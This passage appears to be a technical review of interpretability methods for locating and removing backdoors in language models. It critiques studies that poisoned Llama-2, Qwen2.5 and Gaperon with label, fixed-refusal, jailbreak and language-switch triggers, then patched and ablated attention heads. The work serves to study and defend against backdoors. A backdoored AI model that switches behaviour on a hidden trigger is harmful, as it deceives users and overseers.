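Averages also include differences unrelated to the trigger, although Yu and colleagues describe the averaged patterns as "solely attributable to the backdoor". Suppose a head outputs 2 units on some topics and 6 on others, with or without a trigger. If its average is 4, patching that in adds 2 units on the first topics and subtracts 2 on the others. The resulting changes in probability needn't cancel out, so the head can get a score without responding to the trigger. Also patching in the average over untriggered inputs, and subtracting its effect, would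 control for this.

### Gaussian noise and neutral words

Another way to make an untriggered input is to keep the prompt and damage the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues did this in most of their experiments by replacing the trigger tokens' embeddings (their vectors at the model's input) with random Gaussian noise. When they read the model's output in 10 test cases, 6 were degenerate text, such as repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags. Those runs compared a model writing French with a model that had partly broken down.

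They then repeated some of the measurements, replacing each trigger token with a neutral word drawn at random from 50 common English words such as "the" and "of". They used 30 prompts, with five random replacements for each, and patched the whole residual stream at the last position rather than individual heads.

| Measurement | Gaussian noise | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|
| Median logit difference with the trigger damaged | −0.9 | −2.4 |
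| Recovery at layer 3 | 1% | 47% |
| Recovery at layers 7, 15 and 31 | within about 3 points of neutral words | within about 3 points of noise |
| Effect lost when the last position is patched out | over 100% | about 95% |

A loss above 100% means the patched run favoured French even less than the run with the damaged trigger did. No loss exceeded 100% with neutral words, which suggests that part of the effect under noise came from disruption and not just from losing the trigger.

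The different baselines can't explain the gap at layer 3. With the trigger intact, the median logit difference was about +5.5, so the denominator of the recovery formula is about 6.4 under noise and 7.9 with neutral words. The same shift in logits would therefore give a slightly higher recovery percentage under noise, but the measured percentage was far lower. Kulumba and colleagues explain that heads in layers 4 to 7 still have to read the other trigger positions, which contain nothing coherent under noise.

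They conclude that their main findings hold under both methods, including the finding that most of the trigger's information reaches the last position around layers 4 and 5. That is hard to reconcile with a recovery of 47% by layer 3. They also didn't rescore individual heads using neutral words, although the original scores come from layers 3 to 6, where the choice of replacement made the most difference.

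Zhang and Nanda had already recommended replacing key tokens with similar ones instead of adding noise, because noise gives the model inputs unlike its training data. In the John and Mary sentences, the heads that copy the right name normally put 0.58 of their attention on it. Under noise, they put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that normally direct this attention brought back the full logit difference after a token replacement, but only about half of it after noise. The results on Gaperon-8B support this advice, at least for early layers. Lasnier and colleagues' matched fake triggers follow it more closely than random common words do.

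### Gradient approximations

Attribution patching avoids the million separate runs by estimating every head's effect from gradients:

estimated effect = gradient of the score × (stored output − current output)

One backward pass gives the gradients for all the heads. The gradient estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate throughout the replacement, which is a poor assumption for behaviour that turns on abruptly. Suppose that in the invented refusal example the probability of refusing is 1 / (1 + e^(13 − units)). On an untriggered input with 8 units, the probability is 0.7% and its gradient is 0.66 percentage points per unit. The estimated gain from head A's 6 units is therefore about 4 percentage points. Actually patching head A raises the probability to 73%, a gain about 18 times as large.

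Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured such errors on ordinary tasks in models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task. One GPT-2 head ranked 7th by exact patching but only 27th by the estimate. Most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, so Zhang and Wang add a correction for the curvature of that response:

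corrected effect = estimated effect + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the component's output and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. The correction moved the GPT-2 head up to 12th, but it can overshoot when the change is large. On one task with the small model Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the change into five smaller steps brought the error down to 18%.

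In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) describe a remedy that takes less compute. They found that attribution patching's error for a given component tends to be similar across prompts of the same task, so exact patching on a few prompts gives a correction for the component's average effect on the rest. For attention heads on a factual-completion task, this reduced the error in the average effects by 75% to 79%. The method might carry over to backdoors, since the ACIE is also an average over prompts and one of the two models they tested was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Yu and colleagues backdoored. However, nobody has shown that the errors are similar across prompts when the behaviour is a backdoor.

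Attention can also behave like a switch. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight w becomes large only after its attention score has changed by about log(1/w), or about 7 for a weight of 0.001. A later head that ignores a position until an earlier head marks it as part of a trigger would therefore add almost nothing to a gradient estimate. The three backdoor studies in this section used exact patching, so their rankings don't have this problem.

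### Heads that last-position scoring can miss

Yu and colleagues score each head only at the last token of the prompt, so they can miss a head that matters to a backdoor but writes nothing useful there. When "Current year: 2024." comes before a request, one head might combine information from the phrase at the token "2024", and another might later copy the result to the end of the prompt. Patching the first head's output at the last position would do nothing, although removing that head at every position would stop the backdoor. This is an inference from how attention works, and Yu and colleagues don't test for such heads.

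Some evidence suggests that models can assemble triggers in stages. In the 1-billion-parameter Gaperon model, Lasnier and colleagues found that the German trigger first registered at an intermediate trigger token and moved to the final one around layer 12, but they didn't see this in the larger models. Kulumba and colleagues put the trigger at the end of the prompt, so the last trigger token is also the last token of the prompt. Their finding that the signal passes through that one position may not hold when a whole request comes after the trigger.

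Patching a head at every position avoids the problem, as Zhang and Nanda did with GPT-2 small. The two inputs must have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up, which is another reason to use fake triggers of equal length. Alternatively, an experimenter can prevent a layer's heads from reading the trigger by zeroing the keys and values at the trigger's positions. Kulumba and colleagues found with this test that layers 0 and 17 were critical, but they scored individual heads only in four other layers.

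### Probability gains that leave the text unchanged

In the two-token example, patching head F made the French word four times as likely, but the English word still had a probability of 0.96, so a model that always outputs the most likely token would produce the same text.

Because the CIE uses per-token probability, it can be large even when the whole refusal remains unlikely. Suppose a refusal is ten tokens long, its first token has a probability of 0.0001 without the trigger, and each later token is certain once the first has appeared. The per-token probability is then 0.0001^(1/10), or about 0.40. If a patch raises it to 0.60, the CIE is 0.20, but the probability of the whole refusal has only risen from 0.01% to 0.6%.

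Yu and colleagues report that in Llama-2-7B with the fixed-refusal backdoor, patching in one head of layer 30 raised the per-token probability of the refusal by about 20%. Yet the attack success rate stayed at 100% when they removed the four highest-scoring heads. Other heads may have compensated, or the refusal may have become less likely while remaining the most likely reply.

For the jailbreak, the CIE and the ASR also measure compliance differently. The CIE measures the probability of one particular compliant reply, while the ASR counts any reply without a refusal keyword. A head that makes the model comply in different words could therefore have a low CIE and still raise the ASR.

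Patching and removal can also give different results for whole layers. In Gaperon-8B, patching in the attention output of layer 17 restored an average of 22% of the French-English logit difference, with a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts. In preliminary tests, however, neither zeroing that output nor knocking out the layer's heads individually reduced the trigger's effect enough to confirm a causal role. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the layer may matter only for some prompts.

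## Removing heads: replacement values, controls and compensation

Patching a head's output from a triggered run into an untriggered run shows what the head can contribute to the backdoor. To test whether the backdoor depends on the head, an experimenter must remove the head's contribution on triggered inputs and measure how often the backdoor still works. The result depends on what replaces the head's output, how many heads are removed at once, and how the rest of the network responds.

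### Six replacement values

If a(x) is a head's output on input x, every form of ablation subtracts it from the residual stream and adds a replacement, r:

new residual stream = old residual stream − a(x) + r

| Ablation | Replacement r | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Does the backdoor survive if the head writes nothing? |
| Mean | The average of a(x′) over a stated dataset | Does it depend on how the head's output varies across that dataset? |
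| Resampling | a(x′) for an input x′ drawn at random from a dataset | Does it survive if the head responds to some other input? |
| Counterfactual | a(x′) for a matched input with no working trigger | Does it depend on the head's response to the trigger? |
| Uniform attention | The head's output with equal weight on every position it can read | Does it depend on where the head attends? |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage on a stated dataset | How much does the model lose if the head carries no information about the input? |

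*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls an ablation total if r carries no information about the current input. Zero, mean, resampling and optimal ablation are total. Counterfactual ablation (the "patching out" described earlier) is not, because the matched prompt shares most of its text with the original. Uniform attention is not total either, because the head still averages over the current prompt.

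Names for ablation methods vary between papers, so the formula is more reliable than the name. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes uniform attention as mean ablation, and *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) uses "random ablation" to mean replacing a head's output with that of a different, randomly chosen head.

### The dataset behind the mean

Yu and colleagues average each head's output over triggered inputs to induce a backdoor. The same average would be useless as a replacement value for removing a backdoor, because it would restore the triggered output that the ablation had just removed.

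In the invented refusal example, the model refuses at 13 units. Heads A and B each write 6 units on triggered inputs and nothing otherwise, and head C always writes 8. For harmless triggered requests, the table shows the effect of replacing the outputs of A and B together.

| Replacement for A and B | Total units | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 + 6 + 8 = 20 | 100% |
| Zero | 0 + 0 + 8 = 8 | 0% |
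| Mean over untriggered inputs | 0 + 0 + 8 = 8 | 0% |
| Mean over a set with 10% triggered inputs | 0.6 + 0.6 + 8 = 9.2 | 0% |
| Mean over a set with 50% triggered inputs | 3 + 3 + 8 = 14 | 100% |
| Mean over triggered inputs | 6 + 6 + 8 = 20 | 100% |
| Resampled from a 50% set, same prompt for both heads | 20 or 8 | 50% |
| Resampled from a 50% set, separate prompts | 20, 14 or 8 | 75% |

Replacing both heads' outputs with their means over an even mix of triggered and untriggered prompts stops the heads from responding to the trigger, but the backdoor still works every time. An experimenter could easily conclude that the heads don't matter. Taking the means over only untriggered prompts, ideally with a fake trigger in each, avoids this mistake.

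Zeroing head C stops the refusal, as before, but mean ablation changes nothing because the head's mean output is 8 on any dataset. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into a reference average and a deviation from it. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. In a pilot test, the practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads. The researchers therefore used zero ablation, but took a large effect only as evidence of "necessity under complete removal".

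### Why zero can be an extreme value

Zeroing is the oldest and simplest of these methods. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Michel and colleagues introduced it in 2019, tested BERT's 144 heads across several tasks, and found that most contributed very little. But if a head's output is never near zero in ordinary use, zeroing it gives later layers a residual stream unlike any they processed in training.

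Normalisation makes the disruption from zeroing a head worse. Before each attention or MLP layer, models such as Llama rescale the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose the stream is (3, 4) and one head always supplies the whole of the 4. Rescaled to length 1, the stream is (0.6, 0.8). Zeroing the head leaves (3, 0), which becomes (1, 0). Every later component receives a first coordinate two-thirds larger than before, although the head never wrote to it.

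Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put replacement values on a common scale. They worked with pairs of true and false statements, but the formula carries over to triggers:

λ = 2 × (r − midpoint) / (triggered output − untriggered output)

λ is 1 for the triggered output, −1 for the untriggered output and 0 for the midpoint between them. Zeroing head A gives λ = −1, just as removing the trigger does. But a head that writes 8 units with the trigger and 4 without it has a midpoint of 6, so zeroing it gives λ = 2 × (0 − 6) / 4 = −3, three times as far from the midpoint as its normal untriggered output. If the backdoor then fails, the cause may be the loss of the 4 units that the head writes on every input.

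Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation, the first of which is deletion, the loss of information about the input that later layers use. The second is spoofing, which adds false information, so that later layers process the input as if it were a different one or receive contradictory signals. Optimal ablation minimises spoofing by replacing the head's output with the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the intact model's. There is no formula for this constant, so researchers find it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and trains for up to 1,000 steps.

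Li and Janson compared the methods on the John and Mary sentences, ablating each attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small in turn:

| | Zero | Resampling | Mean | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median component) | 11.1% | 17.7% | 33.0% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.828 | 0.825 | 0.907 |

Replacing a component's output with the optimal constant removes as much information about the input as replacing it with zero. If the optimal constant causes only 11% of the damage that zero does, the other 89% comes from the choice of zero as the replacement value. Zero ablation also produces the ranking of components least similar to that from counterfactual ablation, so it can change which heads look important as well as how important they look.

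The gap between zero and mean ablation is sometimes much smaller. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for removing the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Performance on GSM8K fell by 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation. On plain arithmetic, it fell by 60% and 55%. Both differences are within the variation between runs. Yu and colleagues use only zero ablation, so it's unclear whether the gap would be large or small for the heads they removed.

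Optimal ablation can fail to identify the heads behind a backdoor if the dataset contains only triggered inputs. The best constants for heads A and B are then their triggered outputs of 6 each, so the model refuses exactly as before and both heads appear unimportant. An even mixture of triggered and untriggered inputs reveals their importance, because any pair of constants makes the model treat both kinds alike and get half of them wrong. But the constants might still make the model refuse every time, so optimal ablation is better suited to measuring how much information a head carries than to disabling a backdoor.

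### Uniform attention

An experimenter can also let a head keep writing but stop it from selecting what it reads. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, do this by multiplying the head's query matrix or its key matrix by a very small number, ε:

attention weights = softmax(ε × query-key products / √d)

As ε approaches zero, the attention scores become equal, so the token at position i puts a weight of 1/i on itself and on each earlier token. The head then outputs the plain average of their values. Multiplying the value matrix by ε instead shrinks the output towards zero, which approximates zero ablation.

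Scaling the queries has the same effect as scaling the keys only if each head has its own keys. In Qwen2.5-7B, seven query heads share each set of keys, so scaling the keys would flatten the attention patterns of all seven. To ablate one head, the experimenter has to scale its queries.

Uniform attention can leave much of the trigger signal in place. Head E in the earlier example puts a weight of 0.1 on the trigger and contributes 6 units. Uniform attention cuts the weight to 0.01 and the contribution to 0.6 units at position 100, but leaves both unchanged at position 10. If the backdoor still works after this ablation on short prompts, that is therefore weak evidence that the head is unnecessary.

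### When single-head effects do not add up

If removing one head lowers the attack success rate (ASR) by 10 points and removing another lowers it by 15, removing both may not lower it by 25. Heads A and B show how far the combined effect can differ from the sum. As before, either head is enough for the model to refuse at a threshold of 13 units, but both are needed at 17. The table also gives the probability of refusing, 1 / (1 + e^(threshold − units)).

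| Heads removed | Units | Threshold 13 | Threshold 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | refusal (99.9%) | refusal (95.3%) |
| A | 14 | refusal (73.1%) | answer (4.7%) |
| B | 14 | refusal (73.1%) | answer (4.7%) |
| A and B | 8 | answer (0.7%) | answer (0.01%) |

At the lower threshold, removing either head alone leaves the ASR at 100%, so the separate effects sum to zero, but removing both heads reduces the ASR to 0%. At the higher threshold, removing either head alone reduces the ASR from 100% to 0%, so the separate effects sum to 200 percentage points, twice the largest possible drop.

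Probabilities are less misleading than the ASR, but their changes don't add up either. At the lower threshold, the falls from removing each head separately total 54 points, while removing both gives a fall of 99. At the higher threshold, the figures are 181 and 95. Only changes in the log-odds of refusing add up, since each head lowers them by 6 and the pair lowers them by 12, whatever the threshold. Even this can fail in a real network, because later heads' inputs depend on earlier heads' outputs.

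Ahmad and colleagues observed such an interaction between two MLP neurons that, in three of their four models, carried much of the signal for whether the model classified a statement as true. Weakening both neurons together changed the contributions of later components by more than the sum of the changes from weakening each alone. They explain that when they weakened only one neuron, the other still carried part of the signal.

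For the same reason, effects measured separately can't be treated as shares of a total. Kulumba and colleagues found that patching in the last MLP layer restores 62% of the French trigger's effect, and patching in layer 17's attention restores 22%. They add the two and assign the remaining 16% to distributed contributions and interactions. But they also measured effects of −5% to −20% for MLP layers in between, which they consider an artefact of patching one component into a damaged run. The 16% comes from subtraction, so it doesn't measure the contribution of everything else.

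### Self-repair

Head B writes the same 6 units whether or not head A is removed, and those are enough. Researchers use the term self-repair when later components change their output after an ablation and make up for part of the loss.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) described this compensation in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family as it completed factual statements. They measured each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's preferred token when passed straight to the final step that produces logits. The total effect is how far that logit falls when one ablates the layer and lets everything downstream respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation may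 also disrupt later layers.

McGrath and colleagues replaced one layer's attention output with outputs from 15 other prompts, then measured the other layers' direct effects again. When they ablated layer 18 in their worked example, layer 20's attention raised the preferred token's logit more than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. Many later MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. Dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, can't be the cause because they trained the model without it. The later layers only partly compensated for the ablation, and the experiment ablated whole attention layers, not single heads.

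The next major study was Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). As *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) presents it, their measure is:

change in logit ≈ −(direct effect of the head) + self-repair

If a head directly adds 2 to a logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.5, self-repair accounts for the other 1.5. According to Ahmad and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. They attributed part of it to the final normalisation, and part to late MLP neurons that counteract an earlier head and do so less when it is removed.

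Ahmad and colleagues disagree about the single mechanism. They argue that most apparent repair comes from components that already opposed the signal and oppose it less as it weakens. A backup component would contribute a constant amount until the signal fell below some level, whereas a component already opposing the signal should respond in proportion to it. They weakened the main neurons by measured amounts in four chat models and tracked 81 later directions, mostly single neurons. The contributions of 68 directions changed linearly, with 52 opposing the signal and 16 passing it on. Changes in normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined.

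This is good evidence of a proportional response, although the test was easier than it may seem. Lines fitted to three signal levels predicted the values between them with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, but Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves might have predicted them too. They also selected directions that the weights link to words for true and false, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere. Their evidence on attention heads comes from GPT-2 small on the John and Mary sentences, where seven of the ten heads they could test acted as counterweights.

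*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) shows that the main source of compensation can change with the number of heads removed. With ten heads zeroed in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Heads outside two named groups, together with the MLP layers, supplied 0.51 of that. The remainder came from the final normalisation and from weaker suppression by heads that normally lower the answer's logit. Once 20 heads were zeroed, the MLP layers and the heads outside the two groups supplied at least twice as much as the weaker suppression did. The study calls their contribution a backup response, but it is a net change across many components, so it could include counterweights of the kind Ahmad and colleagues describe.

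Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone can miss those that compensate when others are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows this in GPT-2 small, where earlier work had identified eight backups for the three heads that copy the right name. When the researchers ranked the other 141 heads this way, a backup outranked a non-backup 60% of the time, little better than the 50% expected by chance. When they instead ranked heads by how much their importance grew after the three name-copying heads were removed, the figure rose to 94%.

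Fine-tuning may strengthen these backups. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* reports that self-repair for one GPT-2 head increased steadily as training on the John and Mary sentences continued, until it changed abruptly. The researchers describe this as an initial investigation. If it holds for backdoors, the training that implants one might also produce heads that partly take over when the main heads responsible for it are removed.

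An experimenter can distinguish self-repair from redundancy by recording the other heads' outputs before and after the ablation, but not from the ASR alone. If the backdoor survives and those outputs are unchanged, as with head B, the other heads were already sufficient. If the outputs have moved towards the backdoor output, later components are compensating.

### A sound ablation test

These problems suggest the following procedure for testing whether a set of heads is necessary for a backdoor and specific to it.

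1. **Choose the heads on one set of prompts and test them on another.** Among 1,024 heads with no effect at all, random noise would still put the top 32 more than two standard deviations above zero on average. Fresh prompts remove that advantage.

2. **State the replacement value and where it applies.** *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) gives a clear example, zeroing each chosen head's slice of the input to the output matrix at every token position. Removing a head only at the end of the prompt would let it act at earlier positions, and possibly while the model writes its reply.

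3. **Remove 1, 2, 4, 8 and more heads together.** This can expose pairs like A and B, which look irrelevant one at a time. The curve need not fall steadily: when Yu and colleagues went from 16 to 32 heads on Qwen's refusal backdoor, the ASR rose from 82% to 91%.

4. **Compare with random heads from the same layers.** *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes how to match them. For every layer in which the researchers removed k chosen heads, the control removed k others from that layer. Otherwise a difference could simply reflect the layers involved.

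5. **Rescore the remaining heads and remove the new leaders.** If the backdoor survives the first removal, this step looks for the backups.

6. **Measure ordinary tasks and read the replies.** A model that can no longer write coherent text also scores zero on a test for a fixed refusal.

7. **Keep only the chosen heads.** Ablating all the others tests whether the set is sufficient without the rest of the attention heads, a harder test than patching its activations into an otherwise intact model.

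The fourth step needs more than one random set. In the Llama-3.1-8B study, removing five random heads lowered performance on GSM8K by 6% on average, with a standard deviation of almost 6 points, so some random sets were evidently quite harmful. If the chosen set were no different from a random one, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of doing more damage than all of 20 random sets. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* uses five random orderings and removes more and more heads from the top of each. This gives a useful reference band, but the points along one ordering are not independent samples.

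The backdoor studies only partly meet this standard. Yu and colleagues compare their steering vector, described below, with vectors built from random groups of 32 heads, but their ablation table has no random-head control. Lasnier and colleagues compare the top heads with equal numbers of random ones, redrawn for each example, and find a clear difference for the German trigger but none for French in the two larger models. They don't say that they matched the random heads by layer.

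The sixth step can reverse a conclusion. In *SafeSeek*, a later study with the same first author as *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained masks to find neurons whose removal disables a backdoor. When they left out one part of the training method, the resulting mask cut the ASR of a refusal backdoor from 100% to zero. It also cut the model's score on GSM8K from 72.5% to zero and its score on MMLU, a knowledge test with four options per question, from 68.8% to 25.9%, which is about what guessing would give. They attribute the zero ASR to the collapse of the model, not to successful removal of the backdoor.

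The result of the final step depends heavily on the replacement value. In the refusal example with a threshold of 13, zeroing every head except A and B leaves 12 units, so the model answers, even though A and B are the only heads that respond to the trigger. If the experimenter instead replaces the other heads with their averages over untriggered inputs, head C still contributes its 8 units and the model refuses.

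*SafeSeek* includes a keep-only test for the refusal backdoor, on neurons in both the attention and MLP layers. Keeping about 1.7% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, or 6.8% in Qwen3-8B, preserved an ASR of 100% on triggered inputs and gave almost no refusals on untriggered ones. A fixed refusal is an easy case because the remaining neurons only have to produce one memorised sentence. A jailbreak reply depends on the request, so it would probably need more of the network.

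### Locating a behaviour and editing it

Even if heads pass all these tests, changing them may not be the best way to remove the backdoor. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) examined this question for facts stored in language models. Earlier work had used a form of activation patching to identify the MLP layers most involved in recalling a fact, and had used the results to justify editing those layers. Hase and colleagues edited facts at different layers and found that a layer's patching score barely helped predict how well an edit there would work.

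Patching identifies where information passes through the network, whereas an edit works wherever a change can alter the output. In the refusal example, an experimenter could leave the responsible heads, A and B, alone and subtract 8 units from the residual stream after them. A harmless triggered request would then reach 12 units instead of 20, and the model would answer it. But the edit would not be specific to the backdoor, because a harmful request would also fall from 15 units to 7, and the model would comply with it.

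Yu and colleagues summed the average outputs of the 32 highest-scoring heads on triggered inputs, then subtracted the resulting vector from the residual stream at a single layer. For the fixed-refusal backdoor in Llama-2-7B, this cut the ASR from 100% to 4.7% at the best layer, whereas zeroing the same 32 heads only cut it to 69.5%. Across their experiments, subtracting the vector worked best in early and middle layers and had almost no effect after layer 27, although one of the high-scoring heads for the refusal backdoor is in layer 30.

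The comparison is somewhat biased towards the vector, because 4.7% is the lowest figure across all the layers tested. Even at their most effective, vectors from random groups of heads left the ASR at about 90%, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the result. The vector's success doesn't show that the 32 heads are necessary for the backdoor, because subtracting their average output on triggered inputs could also cancel a signal that other heads write in the same direction.

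## Ablation results in fine-tuned chat models

Yu and colleagues directly tested whether a few heads are responsible for a backdoor in a chat model. They implanted three backdoors in each of two models, ranked the heads by patching, and zeroed up to 32 at once. Zeroing 32 heads almost eliminated one backdoor but barely weakened another.

### Six backdoored models

The starting models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the chat version of Llama-2-7B. Each was trained separately with the changed-label, fixed-refusal and jailbreak backdoors, giving six pairings of model and backdoor. The training data for each model contained only about 100 poisoned examples.

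Yu and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's original weight matrices and trains a small addition to each:

new matrix = original matrix + B × A

B and A are narrow matrices with far fewer entries than the original. Yu and colleagues attached such a pair to each of the query, key, value and output matrices in the attention layers and to all three matrices in the MLP layers. Training could therefore place the backdoor in either kind of layer. But a head can matter to the backdoor even if its own weights changed little, because an altered MLP in an earlier layer changes the head's input.

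Before looking at heads, Yu and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal representations as input. Support vector machines and small neural networks could both learn to recognise the backdoor, and the neural networks generalised better. Yu and colleagues conclude that the backdoor signal builds up from layer to layer and finally encodes the tokens of the backdoor output. Probes give weaker evidence than interventions, since a probe can detect information that the model never uses. A probe could also be detecting the trigger's own words, which an unpoisoned model would represent too.

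They then ranked every head by its average causal indirect effect, the rise in the probability of the backdoor output when they patched the head's average triggered activation into an untriggered run. Finally, they zeroed the top 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 heads together and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on a sample of 256 triggered inputs. The models always chose the most likely next token, so sampling added no randomness. Without a trigger, the ASR was zero in all six cases.

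### Removing up to 32 heads

The table gives the ASR in per cent for most of the steps. The last column gives the fall in ASR at 32 heads as a share of the starting value.

| Model and backdoor | No heads removed | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, label | 100 | 98.39 | 95.16 | 29.03 | 9.68 | 90% |
| Llama-2, refusal | 100 | 100 | 99.22 | 98.44 | 69.53 | 30% |
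| Llama-2, jailbreak | 75.78 | 60.94 | 11.72 | 7.81 | 3.52 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5, label | 91.94 | 90.32 | 85.48 | 59.68 | 30.65 | 67% |
| Qwen2.5, refusal | 100 | 100 | 87.50 | 82.42 | 90.62 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, jailbreak | 78.91 | 75.00 | 77.34 | 66.80 | 54.30 | 31% |

According to the abstract, removing about 3% of the heads reduces the ASR by "over 90%". The drop is that large in two of the six cases, both in Llama-2. The relative drop averages 54% overall, 72% for Llama-2 and 36% for Qwen2.5, even though the 32 ablated heads are a larger share of Qwen2.5's heads. Only the Llama-2 label backdoor's ASR fell by more than 90 percentage points.

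*Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the version of the study by Yu, Zhou and colleagues for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, repeats both figures in its abstract. The claim is accurate for the best cases but misleading about backdoors in these two models generally.

The Llama-2 jailbreak is the best evidence that a backdoor can depend on a small set of heads. Removing one head cut the attack success rate by a fifth, and removing eight, less than 1% of the total, cut it by 85%. The abstract's figure of 3% is therefore too cautious for this backdoor.

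The Llama-2 label backdoor behaved differently. With the eight highest-ranked heads ablated, the model still gave the wrong label 95% of the time, and ablating 16 heads lowered the rate to 29%. Yu and colleagues conclude from such cases that the heads must act together to affect the ASR. If they meant that the backdoor needs all of these heads, removing the first one should have stopped it, as removing A or B did in the invented refusal example with a threshold of 17. Instead, the rest of the model could still produce the backdoor behaviour without the top eight heads, which looks like redundancy, perhaps with some self-repair.

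Alternatively, the ranking may be wrong, since patching in underrates heads that can't start the backdoor alone. One or two such heads ranked 9 to 16 could account for the whole fall from 95% to 29%. Zeroing only ranks 9 to 16, with the top eight left in place, would help distinguish this from redundancy. If the backdoor survived, the top eight heads would be able to replace the others. If it failed, the second group would contribute something the top eight couldn't.

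In Qwen2.5, the ASR does not always fall as more heads are removed, although Yu and colleagues also write that it "consistently decreases". The refusal backdoor's ASR rose from 82% to 91% between 16 and 32 heads, and the jailbreak's rose from 73% to 77% between two and eight. Some heads in the second half of the refusal ranking may have contributed to normal answers, so removing them made refusal more likely again. An independent replication saw the refusal rate fall between 16 and 32 heads, so the rise may be specific to one trained model.

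### How precise the figures are

All the label percentages, including those for the vector described below, are multiples of 1/62 (9.68% is 6/62 and 91.94% is 57/62), which suggests that Yu and colleagues measured the label backdoor on 62 articles. This is plausible because they count only Sports articles, one of four categories, and a quarter of 256 inputs is 64. The refusal and jailbreak percentages are all multiples of 1/256.

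A count of 6 in 62 has a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 19.6%. The starting rate was 62 out of 62, so the true relative drop for Llama-2's label backdoor could be between about 80% and 95%. One more wrong label would have reduced the measured drop to 89% and left only one case above 90%.

The Llama-2 jailbreak result is much firmer. After ablation, 9 of 256 attacks still succeed, which is a rate of 3.5%, with an interval of about 1.9% to 6.5%. Even at the top of that range, the attack success rate falls by 91% relative to the original 75.78%.

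These intervals account only for variation in the choice of test prompts. The table has one value per cell, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if Yu and colleagues retrained the same backdoor with a different random seed. With six pairings and no repeats, a difference between two rows could come from the model, the type of backdoor or one particular training run.

### What the missing controls leave open

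The ablation table has no row for randomly chosen heads and no measure of the model's performance on ordinary inputs. How much these omissions matter depends on the backdoor, because the backdoors are scored by different rules and a model damaged by ablation would score differently under each.

For the label backdoor, any answer other than World counts as a failure of the attack. A model that picked one of the four labels at random would answer World for 25% of Sports articles. Qwen2.5's remaining ASR of 30.65% is close to that rate. Llama-2's 9.68% is clearly lower, so uniform guessing doesn't explain it. But Llama-2's ASR would be the same whether the model had gone back to answering Sports or had started answering Business.

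The refusal is even easier to disrupt, since the attack succeeds only if the reply contains one exact sentence. Yet Llama-2 still produced that sentence on 98% of triggered prompts with 16 heads zeroed. This result is a weak substitute for the missing control. It shows that zeroing 16 heads doesn't always damage Llama-2 enough to disable a backdoor, although a memorised sentence is easier to produce than most text.

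The scoring rule has the opposite effect for the jailbreak, because it counts incoherent replies as successes. The fall to 3.52% in Llama-2 therefore means that the model was refusing again, or at least writing phrases typical of refusals. This makes the jailbreak the strongest result in the table in this respect too. It still doesn't show that the ablation affected only the jailbreak, because the ASR would be just as low if zeroing the heads had made Llama-2 refuse everything, including harmless requests.

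The same rule could understate the effect in Qwen2.5. If removing heads stopped the jailbreak on some prompts but garbled the reply, those prompts would still count as successful attacks, so the backdoor could have weakened by more than 31%.

Swapping the lists of heads between backdoors would be a useful control. Yu and colleagues had three backdoored versions of each model, so an experimenter could zero the jailbreak backdoor's top 32 heads in the version with the refusal backdoor. If the refusal rate fell as much as it did with the refusal backdoor's own list, the lists would mostly contain heads that Llama-2 or Qwen2.5 needs for any task. Otherwise, the result would support a link between particular heads and a particular backdoor.

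### The backdoor vector

Yu and colleagues then tested whether the same heads could turn the backdoor on. They added the backdoor vector V, the sum of the top 32 heads' average outputs on triggered prompts, to the residual stream at the last token of untriggered prompts, or subtracted it on triggered ones. They did this at one layer at a time and reported the best result. For comparison, they built vectors from ten random groups of 32 heads and averaged the results. The table gives the ASR in per cent and repeats the figures for zeroing the top 32 heads.

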